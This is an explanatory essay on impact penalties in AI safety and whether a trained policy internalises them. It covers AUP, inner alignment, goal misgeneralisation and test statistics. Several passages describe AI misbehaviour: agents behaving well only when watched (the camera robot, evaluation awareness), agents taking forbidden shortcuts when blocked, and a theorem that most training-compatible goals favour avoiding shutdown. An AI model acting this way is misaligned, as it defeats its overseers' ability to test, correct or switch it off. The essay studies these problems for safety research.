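# Does Training an Agent on an Impact Penalty Make It Internalise the Penalty?

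## Impact penalties and the gap between a reward and a learned policy

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward, so that the agent scores less the more it changes the world by some chosen measure. The idea comes from AI safety research and is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. Researchers have mostly focused on what the formula should measure and what it should compare that measurement with. It is a separate question whether an agent trained with the penalty will keep acting in line with it after training, in situations that training didn't include. The answer depends on how rewards shape behaviour.

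### Reward, policy and training

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an agent that must move a box across a room while a vase of water stands in its path. Suppose the agent is a household robot. At each moment the room is in some state, which includes the positions of the robot and the box and the condition of the vase. The robot takes an action, such as a step forward or to the left. Its policy is the rule that determines its action from what it observes. For a very small problem, the policy can be a table with one row per state. In most modern systems it is a neural network, a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a camera image into a motor command.

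The reward is a number that the designers' code computes as the robot acts. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every step. Reinforcement learning methods use such numbers to improve a policy by trial and error. The robot starts out moving mostly at random, and some attempts earn a higher total than others. The learning algorithm then changes the weights to make the actions that led to higher totals more likely. After enough rounds, the robot carries the box across the room quickly and reliably.

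Now suppose the straight path takes four steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes six. The straight path earns 6 points and the detour 4, so training, working correctly, pushes the robot to take the straight path. As Amodei and colleagues point out, a reward that covers only one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. The designers could deduct points for broken vases, but the robot could also damage walls and electrical sockets, and the designers are unlikely to think of everything.

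The broken vase is a side effect: a change the agent made to its environment that its task did not require and its designers did not want. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with the eggs an agent has to break to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the task requires it. A ban on all irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty, which a large enough reward for the task can outweigh.

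### The penalised reward

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals. With the details of timing left out, it is

R(s) − λ · d(s, baseline)

Here s is the current state of the world, and R(s) is the reward the designers wrote for the task. The baseline is a state to compare s with, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ (lambda) is a non-negative number that sets how heavily the difference counts. The whole expression is the penalised reward, which replaces the task reward in training.

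The baseline fixes which changes the agent has to answer for. An obvious candidate is the state of the room when the robot started. But people live in the room too, and if one of them eats a sandwich the room no longer matches its starting state, so a robot with this baseline scores better if it takes the sandwich away first. Most later proposals therefore compare the present state with the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing, either since the beginning or just at its last step. The sandwich disappears in that imagined world as well, and the robot pays nothing for it. (These baselines have faults of their own.)

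The distance d determines which changes count and how much. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observe that anything an agent does or leaves undone rearranges particles, and that the differences compound over time. A useful measure therefore has to ignore the air the robot stirred up but count damage to the vase.

The best policy depends on λ. Suppose the broken vase adds 1 to the distance, the moved box adds 0.2, and the penalty is subtracted once, at the end of the trip. The straight path now earns 6 − 1.2λ, the detour earns 4 − 0.2λ, and standing still earns nothing. If λ is below 2, the robot still does best by breaking the vase. Between 2 and 20, it does best by taking the detour. Above 20, even the harmless detour earns less than standing still, so the best policy is never to move.

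Designers do not know these thresholds beforehand. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna describes the usual remedy, which is to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent begins to do something useful. She calls the method ad hoc, since too large a step down could skip the good range. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that designers may misjudge where the safe range ends, because the agent may know of some long-term effects that they did not foresee.

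### Two ways to measure impact

One distance measure comes up in much of the experimental work. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is the proposal of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It measures impact by what the agent could still achieve. The designers pick a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the one for the task, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

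Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The index i runs over the auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The "no-op" action does nothing for one step, so Qᵢ(s, no-op) is the total the agent could collect if it first waited. The vertical bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and Σ adds up the sizes.

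Suppose the household robot has two auxiliary goals, one that rewards every moment the vase is standing and one that rewards time spent at the charging dock. If the robot waits, it could collect 10 on the first and 6 on the second. Stepping into the vase reduces the first figure to 0 and, because the dock lies in that direction, raises the second to 7. The penalty is the total size of these changes, 10 + 1 = 11. Stepping around the vase leaves the first figure unchanged and also raises the second to 7, for a penalty of 1. Turner and colleagues then divide the penalty by the total for waiting, here 16, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. They multiply the result by λ and subtract it from the task reward. With λ at 1, this subtracts about 0.69 for stepping into the vase and about 0.06 for stepping around it.

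The gain at the dock counts against the robot just as a loss would, and Turner and colleagues intended this. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes more able to achieve nearly any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The auxiliary goals don't have to mention vases. Alex Turner told AXRP (2021) that in the first experiments they were randomly generated reward functions. The method relies on the fact that an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many others.

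Relative reachability, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from its current state and from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across these states, with gains counted as zero. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it receives a larger penalty than moving the vase.

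### Computing a penalty and having been trained on one

Two quite different kinds of agent can use these formulas. One is a planning agent, which has the formula in its code and runs it before every move. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what each available action would lead to, works out the task reward and the penalty, and takes the action with the best result.

The other machine's designers used the penalty only in training. Their code computed the penalised reward, and the learning algorithm used it to adjust the weights of a network. After training, the designers install only the network in the house, where it takes in an observation and outputs an action. The network contains no λ and no d, unless training happened to produce something in the weights that serves the same function.

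Suppose both robots are moved to a different house, where a glass ornament stands on a low table. The planner applies the same formula to the new room, including the penalty. It may still go wrong if its model does not predict that glass breaks or if the distance measure overlooks ornaments, but an owner who finds it careless can raise λ immediately. The trained network also produces an action for any input, but whether that action avoids the ornament depends on how practice in other rooms shaped its weights. To raise λ, the owner would have to train the network again. The question of internalising a penalty arises only for this second robot. It also applies to commercial language models, because training adjusts their weights and those weights produce the answers users receive.

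Turner and colleagues tested both agents that compute an impact penalty when choosing an action and an agent trained on one. Most were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of a small grid world. They used auxiliary Q-values learned earlier, but calculated the penalty when choosing each action. One agent, Model-free AUP, learned from the penalised reward over 6,000 practice episodes and then acted on what it had learned. Its policy came from a table with an entry for each state-action pair, and it was tested in the same small world where it was trained. Such an agent meets almost no unfamiliar situations, so its behaviour would show little difference between computing a penalty and having been trained on one. The difference can show when a neural network acts in a large world, because most of the situations it will face were not in its training.

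### Outer and inner alignment

The usual terms for this difference come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment is the match between what the designers want and the objective they train on. Inner alignment is the match between that training objective and whatever the trained model pursues. Evan Hubinger explained to AXRP (2021) that human goals and the model's actual objective both have to agree with the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimise.

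Their example of an inner failure is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and in training every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same score, so training doesn't favour an agent that seeks doors over one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors, or it might go just as skilfully to the red objects.

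Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment only for models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search internally for plans that score well on an objective represented inside them. A network may not search at all and may instead act on something closer to habit. The wider sense of inner alignment, which covers any trained model, suits impact penalties better, because a robot acting on habit can also cause side effects such as broken vases.

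An impact penalty involves both the outer and the inner problem. It is meant to fix an outer one, since the task reward left out the vase and the penalty covers it without a specific term for vases. For a trained policy, the fix works only if training carries it into the weights, which is an inner problem. Either part can fail without the other. The robot that takes away the sandwich has learned its penalised reward, but the baseline is flawed. A robot that spared every vase in training and smashes the ornament in the next house may have failed to learn a well-designed penalty.

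A flaw in the reward formula and a flaw in what the robot learned can look alike to someone watching, but scoring the bad behaviour with the penalised reward can help tell them apart. If the score is high, the formula is at fault. If it is low, the formula does penalise the behaviour and the fault lies in what the robot learned, although a robot that was merely clumsy in an unfamiliar room would also score low.

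### How the question came up

The question of whether an agent internalises the penalty hardly arose in early work on impact penalties, because researchers assumed that the agent would optimise whatever objective it was given. Armstrong and Levinstein write the penalty into the AI's utility function, as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R the impact and μ the weight. They stipulate that the AI pursues U, and they work on how to define R so that even a very powerful AI could do no great harm while pursuing it. Turner and colleagues write about learning agents, but they also say they are concerned with the consequences of the optimal policy. Lindner and colleagues make the assumption explicit. They count an effect as a side effect only if it would still occur when an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the reward, and they set aside whatever results from the learning algorithm.

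This was a sensible way to divide the work. If a formula leads to damage even when an agent optimises it perfectly, there is little point in asking how well a network would learn it. But the question of learning still matters for formulas that pass that test, and for some years few people writing about impact penalties took it up.

In June 2019, in work that was not about impact penalties, Hubinger and colleagues argued that once training is finished, a learned model's behaviour no longer depends on the objective that trained it. The model will tend to do well on that objective in cases like those it trained on, because the training algorithm selected it for doing so, but in other cases its behaviour can diverge from the objective. They presented this as a risk to investigate, and said that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers. Later that year, *Impact measurement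 and value-neutrality verification* (Hubinger, 2019) applied the argument to impact penalties, claiming that a penalty in the loss function does little to help if the model is not aligned with that loss.

Naiff and Goel's 2023 review still uses the older framing. It divides the problem of low impact into the choice of baseline, the measure of impact and the agent's model of the world. It does not treat what a network retains of a penalty after training as a separate part of the problem. Naiff and Goel come close to this question near the end, where they suggest using human feedback to teach a model a rough sense of what counts as high impact. They warn that the model may simply learn to manipulate the check, and they call for studies of how far this happens.

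## What it would mean for a policy to internalise a penalty

A household robot that never broke a vase in training may have learned a great deal about side effects or almost nothing. Someone who says that its network internalised the impact penalty could mean any of five things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The policy does its task and incurs little penalty in training.
2. It does the same on a held-out test, which uses new cases from the same source as the training cases.
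3. It does the same on an out-of-distribution test, which uses cases that differ in kind from those in training.
4. It stays careful when nobody applies the penalty and carelessness would earn it more task reward.
5. Something inside the network tracks impact and governs the choice of actions.

The most useful sense of "internalise" is that the robot is careful in new kinds of room with no penalty running, because an owner who relies on the penalty's effect after training needs this. The claim about the inside of the network is about what causes the careful behaviour. If true, it would give some reason to expect the robot to be careful in rooms that nobody has tried.

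Three imaginary robots show how much these claims differ. They all trained in the same simulated house. Vases were the only fragile objects in it, and a green light on a ceiling camera was always on. The vase robot learned to steer around vases. The idle robot learned to do very little and leaves its dock only for the shortest errands. The camera robot learned to be careful when it sees the green light.

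### Training, new rooms and new kinds of room

The training log shows whether the penalty is low in training, and a penalty that is still high at the end refutes the claim. All three robots have a low penalty. To catch the idle robot, the log has to list the task reward and the penalty separately, because at a λ of 20 in the earlier example, standing still scores as well as the detour. The AUP penalty for doing nothing is zero in any room, so the idle robot would do well on any test that measured only the penalty. A long errand in an empty room exposes it, because a robot that had learned what the penalty measures would move freely where there is nothing to break.

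A held-out test uses new rooms from the program that generated the training rooms, with the vases in different places. A jump in a robot's penalty would show that it had memorised its routes. None of the three robots had done so, so the test does not distinguish between them.

The vase robot walks into the glass ornament on the low table, and that one accident is strong evidence that its carefulness does not extend to ornaments. Avoiding the ornament would be weaker evidence that it does, because a room can differ from the training rooms in endless ways. For example, a robot that avoids ornaments may still drag a wet mop across an electrical socket.

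Testers learn most from cases that separate the penalised thing from a proxy, a feature that accompanied it in training but may not accompany it elsewhere. For example, a vase's shape is a proxy for fragility. Besides the ornament, testers could put out an unbreakable plastic vase. A robot that makes a long detour around the plastic vase is probably responding to its shape.

### Taking the penalty away

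The camera robot passes every one of these tests as long as the green light is on. Exposing it requires two trials that differ only in whether the light is on. The shortest path must also lead through something fragile. Otherwise the robot can be careful without taking a longer route, and the trials won't show whether it would still be careful if it had to take one.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports matched trials of this kind for language-model agents. The agents, built on ten models, faced seven computer tasks of the sort an office might assign, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The trials varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official procedure could succeed. The agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 baseline trials, where the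 official procedure was open, and in 37 of 210 trials where it was blocked. The experiment did not involve an impact penalty, but it suggests that if a test for internalising one always leaves an easy and harmless route available, it may miss most of the lapses that would appear when being careful means failing the task.

The effect of removing the penalty depends on whether the robot is still learning. If its weights are fixed, switching off the code that computes the penalty has no effect unless the robot can see some sign of the change. If it is still learning, further training on the task reward alone would teach it to break vases.

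*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) reports this kind of unlearning in a small grid world. A simulated caregiver rewarded an agent for reaching a green square and left after 6,000 practice episodes. The agent then received only a small penalty for each step forward, and it soon stopped going to the square. Another agent had a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used those predictions as its reward after the caregiver left. It kept reaching the square as reliably as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. With a predictor trained on a twelfth of the data, however, the agent learned to move in loops that earned high predicted rewards, and it reached the square less often.

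One could count a penalty as internalised only if its effect on the policy's behaviour survives further training on the task reward alone. Few policies would meet this standard without an internal substitute for the penalty. The standard is too strict for a robot whose weights will never change again, but reasonable for a model that its developers intend to keep training on other tasks.

Testers also have to remove any external shield. Some systems use one to replace a dangerous action with a safe one before the machine carries it out. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a policy trained behind a shield does not inherit the shield's guarantee, so the shield has to stay in place after training. If the system behaves safely with the shield on, testers can't tell from that alone whether the policy would behave safely without it.

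### Behaviour and its cause

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour and any objective the system uses internally to choose its actions. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but has no internal objective of doing so. Whether a network has such an objective depends on its internal structure, and behaviour is only indirect evidence of that structure.

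Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that this indirect evidence has limits even under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent takes whichever decision its own model of the world rates best, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in training are correct, and that observers know how it behaves in training and what results. In one example, a system recommends treatments, and two world models fit all the observations equally well but favour opposite treatments for patients who also take a second drug that acts on blood pressure. Observers can sometimes rule out a decision in advance, and are more likely to if the new condition was already common in training. But they cannot infer from behaviour alone how much harm the agent expects its decisions to cause. This is a serious gap for an impact penalty, because the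 harm an agent expects is much of what we want to know.

Evidence about the cause of the robot's behaviour has to come from inside the network. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that rises with the damage an action would do, whether to vases, ornaments or sockets. They would then have to change the pattern and see whether the robot's choices change too. If strengthening it makes the robot take wider detours and suppressing it makes the robot drive straight through the ornament, the pattern both tracks impact and affects the robot's choices. If suppressing it makes no difference, that pattern doesn't control the robot's choices, though another might. Failing to find such a pattern is only weak evidence that none exists, since the network may represent impact in a form that nobody thought to look for.

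A policy can track impact without impact always governing what it does. The camera robot might contain an accurate measure of impact that influences its path only when the green light is on. The vase robot needs only a vase detector, and the idle robot needs neither a detector nor a measure of impact.

### Failures of competence and failures of goal

A robot that smashes an ornament has failed in competence if it did not foresee the breakage, but the failure lies in its goal if it foresaw the breakage and went ahead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalised this distinction and gave a reason to worry more about goal failures, which is that an agent skilled at pursuing the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states.

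The remedies differ as well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward. Improving the world model should make incompetent failures rarer. But if the learned reward is wrong, a better world model can do harm, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, teaching a robot that glass shatters helps only if its choices already depend on whether things shatter.

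Establishing what a network foresaw is hard, particularly if it acts more from habit than from planning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) offers a practical substitute. It counts a model as capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Suppose the robot reliably walks around ornaments after a few practice runs with a penalty for breaking them. By this definition, it was already capable of avoiding them, and its earlier failure was one of goal. If it needs as much practice as an untrained robot, the failure was one of competence. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

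Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and the ornament example shows a weakness in it. A few practice runs might teach the robot that glass breaks, which may be exactly what it had not known. It would be better to find out what the robot predicts before any practice runs. If it is a language-model agent, we could, for instance, ask it. Even then, a correct answer would not prove that the agent used the prediction when it chose its action.

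Failures that vary from one attempt to the next fit neither description well. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) typically ran models at least 30 times on each question and divided the error into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes between runs. In the 2025 models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. A robot might likewise spare an ornament on most runs and smash it on a few, even though the room is the same each time. A single run would not distinguish this from a wrong goal, so testers need to repeat each trial many times.

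### A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralisation informally as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a paper about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, give a formal definition. Let U be the training objective, S the set of conditions that occur in training, and S̃ a set of new conditions. They call an agent robustly capable with respect to an objective if its policy is the best possible one for that objective under every condition in question. The agent goal misgeneralises on S̃ if

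1. it is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and
2. it is robustly capable on S̃ with respect to some other objective Ũ, while its policies there are very suboptimal with respect to U.

"Very suboptimal" means the agent's expected score on U is far below the best achievable score. The definition requires the agent to be capable both in training and under the new conditions, so it excludes agents that score badly only because they are incompetent.

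For an impact penalty, U is the penalised reward, R − λd. The vase robot's Ũ is the task reward minus a penalty for broken vases, which agrees with U throughout training but ignores the ornament. The camera robot's Ũ includes the penalty only when the green light is on. The idle robot doesn't fit this pattern. If λ was 2.5, the detour would have earned it 3.5 and staying at the dock earned it nothing, so it never learned the penalised reward. If λ was above 20, it did learn that reward, and the designers had set the weight too high.

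No real network is optimal under every condition, so the definition describes an ideal that trained agents approximate to varying degrees. The phrase "very suboptimal" is also a problem for penalties, because an agent can ignore the penalty and still score well. With λ at 2.5, the straight path through the vase scores 3 and the detour scores 3.5. A robot that ignored the penalty would still get six-sevenths of the best score, and might not count as misgeneralising even though it broke something on every trip. Testers should therefore measure the damage separately, in addition to the total score.

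### How many clean trials are enough

A single broken ornament disproves the claim that a robot never breaks ornaments. Clean trials can't prove the claim, however many there are, but they do put an upper limit on how often the robot is likely to fail. If it does damage in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. This is the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

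After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 violations in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but we can't tell from these trials. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 violations in a million uses, and Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test of 5,000 trials has a 61% chance of finding no failures at that rate.

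Many tests are far smaller. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a 100-episode exam for robot skills in which a single safety abort meant failure. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% per episode would pass 37% of the time.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 25 trials in each of 120 rooms, they have 3,000 trials, but those in the same room tend to turn out alike. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per room and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, which would put the bound at roughly 0.34%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number this way is only a rough guide, and recommends calculating the bound with a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

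A clean record also depends on what the testers could detect. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the testers count only the damage that the penalty's own distance measure registers, they will miss any other damage.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a clean record in testing puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures may be concentrated in situations that are rare in the tests and common in use. The camera robot could complete 3,000 clean trials under the green light and then do damage on every errand in a house without a camera. A language model that recognises when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness,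 could produce a clean record that is misleading in the same way. More trials under the green light would lower the bound but would not show how the robot behaves in a house without a camera.

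## Theory: why many policies fit the same penalised reward

Clean trials leave much open, and Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that training also gives much less assurance than it seems to, even though the designers subtracted the penalty on every practice trip and the robot learned to keep it low.

### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger was replying to Alex Turner, who had suggested that an impact measure might keep a powerful agent from doing great damage even if its objective was flawed, and whatever that objective was. That would have to include objectives that went wrong through an inner alignment failure, and Hubinger doubted that a penalty could do much about those. Step by step, his argument is:

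1. Designers normally use an impact measure by adding it to the loss function, which in reinforcement learning means subtracting it from the reward.
2. A model with an inner alignment failure does not pursue what the loss function measures.
3. Adding a term to the loss function therefore does not by itself cure the failure. It changes what the loss function measures, but the model was not pursuing that in the first place.

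Designers do normally put the impact measure in the loss function, and the claim about inner failure is true by definition. The step to the conclusion is less secure, because the loss function not only records what the designers want but is also what the learning algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Adding a term can therefore change which model training produces, and the new model might pursue the new loss.

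Hubinger grants in a footnote that changing the loss might make an aligned model the easiest one for training to find. He is sceptical of relying on this because it seems to him quite hard ever to know whether it will work. His reason concerns what designers can find out, so one could accept it fully and still believe that most robots trained on a penalty turn out to be careful.

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, summarised the point by saying that most uses of impact measures so far did not help with inner alignment, because researchers simply added impact to the outer loss function. Turner came to a similar view. In 2021, the host of AXRP asked him why he had become less optimistic about limiting the impact of very powerful AI. Turner first said that competing firms would keep raising the limits they set on their systems' impact, then added that the approach "doesn't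 engage with issues like inner alignment". These remarks add no new premise to Hubinger's argument, so they don't strengthen it.

In *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, Matthew Barnett was also pessimistic about finding a general way to make learned objectives match training objectives, which he thought would mean solving a huge part of the alignment problem. He suggested training only models with an explicit optimiser at their core, to which designers could add the penalty directly. Hubinger also left room for a measure that someone could verify inside the model, which is different from putting the measure in the loss.

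### Three policies with the same score

The household robot shows how a penalty may work perfectly in training and still leave open what the robot has learned. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.02 for each step and 0.5 for breaking a vase. The 0.5 stands in for whatever penalty an impact measure would assign. The short route takes four steps and goes through a vase, while the long route takes six steps and goes round it.

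Short way: 1 − 4 × 0.02 − 0.5 = 0.42

Long way: 1 − 6 × 0.02 = 0.88

Without the penalty for the vase, the short way would earn 0.92 and training would favour it. So the penalty changes the robot's behaviour in the training rooms, which is consistent with Hubinger's argument.

In those rooms, every vase is red and stands on bare floor, and the long way runs along a carpet. The robot could learn to preserve options, which means taking the quickest way that doesn't make other goals harder to achieve. It could also learn to avoid red things, or to stay on the carpet. All three policies take the long way in every training room and earn 0.88, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the robot learns.

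Now the owner puts a blue vase on the carpet, on the short way. The robot that preserves options goes round it and earns 0.88 again. The robot that avoids red things ignores the vase because it is blue, and the robot that stays on the carpet takes the short way because it is carpeted. Both break the vase and earn 0.42. An owner who tracked only the task reward would pick the wrong robot, because without the penalty the two careless robots earn 0.92 and the careful one earns 0.88.

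The blue vase on the carpet catches both proxies but does not show which of them a careless robot has learned. For that, testers have to vary the colour and the place separately:

| Vase on the short way | Preserve options | Avoid red things | Stay on the carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, off the carpet (training) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Blue, on the carpet | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Red, on the carpet | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
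| Blue, off the carpet | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

If the designers had trained the robot in all four kinds of room, neither proxy would have earned 0.88 in every one. But a policy of avoiding anything shaped like a vase would have, so the designers would need to vary shape next. Varying a feature rules out the proxies that depend on it, but leaves those that depend on features the designers have kept constant.

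A robot could even earn 0.88 without learning any form of the penalty. Hubinger and colleagues describe models that do well in training only because their reasoning or knowledge is limited. For example, a robot might pursue only the task reward but not know that the short way exists. It takes the long way and leaves the vase intact, but it would start breaking vases once it discovered that doing so was quicker.

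### How general the problem is

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the vase example. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies under every training condition, as the penalised reward and a penalty for touching red things do here. If the two objectives diverge widely under some other condition, and the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, then it may output one that pursues the wrong objective under new conditions. Most of this conclusion is already contained in the assumption that the method may output any optimal agent, because some of those agents are bad.

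A handful of blue vases in training would break exact ambiguity, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that a few such cases may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues a proxy. A situation distinguishes a proxy from the true goal if a policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the goal. Because real training rarely finds the best policy, the paper allows training to end anywhere within a small margin of the best score. It proves that if the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than this margin, some policy within the margin pursues the proxy after training and does badly wherever distinguishing situations are common.

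Suppose one training room in 100 has a blue vase on the carpet. The robot that avoids red things earns 0.8754 on average, which is 0.0046 below the best possible. This difference is less than a quarter of the reward the robot loses for each step, so a training run could easily end without removing it. In a house where every vase is blue and stands on the carpet, the same robot earns 0.46 less than the best possible on each trip.

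Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training to minimise worst-case regret would avoid the problem. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy got in a room and the most that any policy could have got there. The robot that avoids red things has zero regret in an ordinary training room and 0.46 in the room with the blue vase. An adversary that picks training rooms for their high regret would keep picking the blue-vase room until the robot stopped breaking the vase. If a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its score in any mix of rooms must be within the same margin of the best possible score.

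This guarantee covers only rooms that the training environment can produce, and it requires a correct reward in each of them. It would not cover a glass ornament if the simulator contained only vases, or a vase that the impact measure left out.

### Why a proxy may be easier to learn than impact

A single camera image can show the colour of a vase or the edge of a carpet, but measuring impact requires comparing possible futures. With two auxiliary goals, calculating the AUP penalty for one step takes four forecasts, two for each goal, one if the agent acts and one if it waits. The network receives none of these forecasts, so to act on impact itself, it would have to develop something like them.

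Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training may favour a proxy over the real objective. They discuss models that search internally for good plans, but much of the reasoning also applies to simpler networks. If red things and penalties reliably go together, the learning algorithm can build that link into the weights, and the network then only has to detect red. A network without the link has to work out the consequences of each action while acting, which takes computation, and its mistakes reduce its reward.

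They compare this with evolution, which left humans caring about food and pain rather than directly about spreading their genes. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe would slightly lower its chance of reproducing twenty years later. The pressure towards proxies is stronger in a complex environment, because proxies save more computation there and more of them are available.

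Proxies may also be simpler to represent. Many objectives agree with the intended one in training, and at least one of them probably has a shorter description. The order in which a network learns its abilities could also matter. Learning algorithms change the weights in small steps, and each step has to improve the score given how the rest of the network works at that moment. A detector for red things is useful almost immediately, but the network must learn to predict futures before a mechanism for comparing them can help. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that models might therefore start with proxies and become robustly aligned later. But in rooms where every vase is red, avoiding red already earns the maximum reward, so the later change would not increase it.

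The training data may show which goal is correct without affecting which goal the model learns. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell from the data that the lamp matters. But a model that aims to press the button and a model that aims to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can, so training, which selects models by their behaviour, doesn't favour either. The robot's training log would likewise show that it lost no reward over red vases until one of them broke. An engineer could learn this from the log, but the robot that avoids red things loses no reward by failing to learn it.

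This reasoning is all informal and does not identify which proxy a network will learn. Colour may not be a strong candidate, since Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape tended to influence what their maze agents pursued in new mazes more than colour did.

The reasoning is also weaker for a model that knows a good deal about harm before the designers introduce a penalty. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of humanlike moral judgments. A language model with this ability might already have a notion of damage, and using it could be easier than learning a new proxy. But being able to judge an action harmful would not guarantee that the judgment affects what the model does.

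### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to derive a probability from the fact that many goals fit an agent's training. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in every state it visited in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the training levels always have a coin at the far end, so the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. For the household robot, the set includes the penalised reward and both proxies.

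They then put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running, and calculate what share of the compatible goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. The proof swaps rewards between states that the agent never visited in training. The agent's training behaviour does just as well under the altered goal, so that goal is also compatible.

Suppose one compatible goal assigns a reward of 10 to being shut down, 1 to each moment in an unfamiliar kitchen, and 0 to everything else that the robot can reach. The robot would get to the kitchen on its third step and could stay there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, so its time in the kitchen is worth

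γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1

If a goal assigns 1 to the kitchen and 10 to shutdown, the kitchen is worth 8.1 in total, which is less than 10, so the robot shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, the kitchen is worth 81 and shutdown 1, so the robot keeps running. Swapping rewards is less effective at making a running robot shut down, because it can collect the shutdown reward only once. If a goal assigns 2 to the kitchen and 1 to shutdown, the robot stays on. It still stays on after the swap, because the kitchen is worth 8.1 and shutdown only 2.

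If there are n places like the kitchen, each goal that favours shutdown produces n different goals that avoid it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in any such family avoid shutdown, which is 90% if n is nine. A place counts if the robot can keep returning to it and its discounted visits add up to more than 1. At a γ of 0.5, the visits to the kitchen would add up to only 0.5, so the swap might not work. More places count as γ gets closer to 1.

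Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Each goal in the compatible set is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state that it visited in training.

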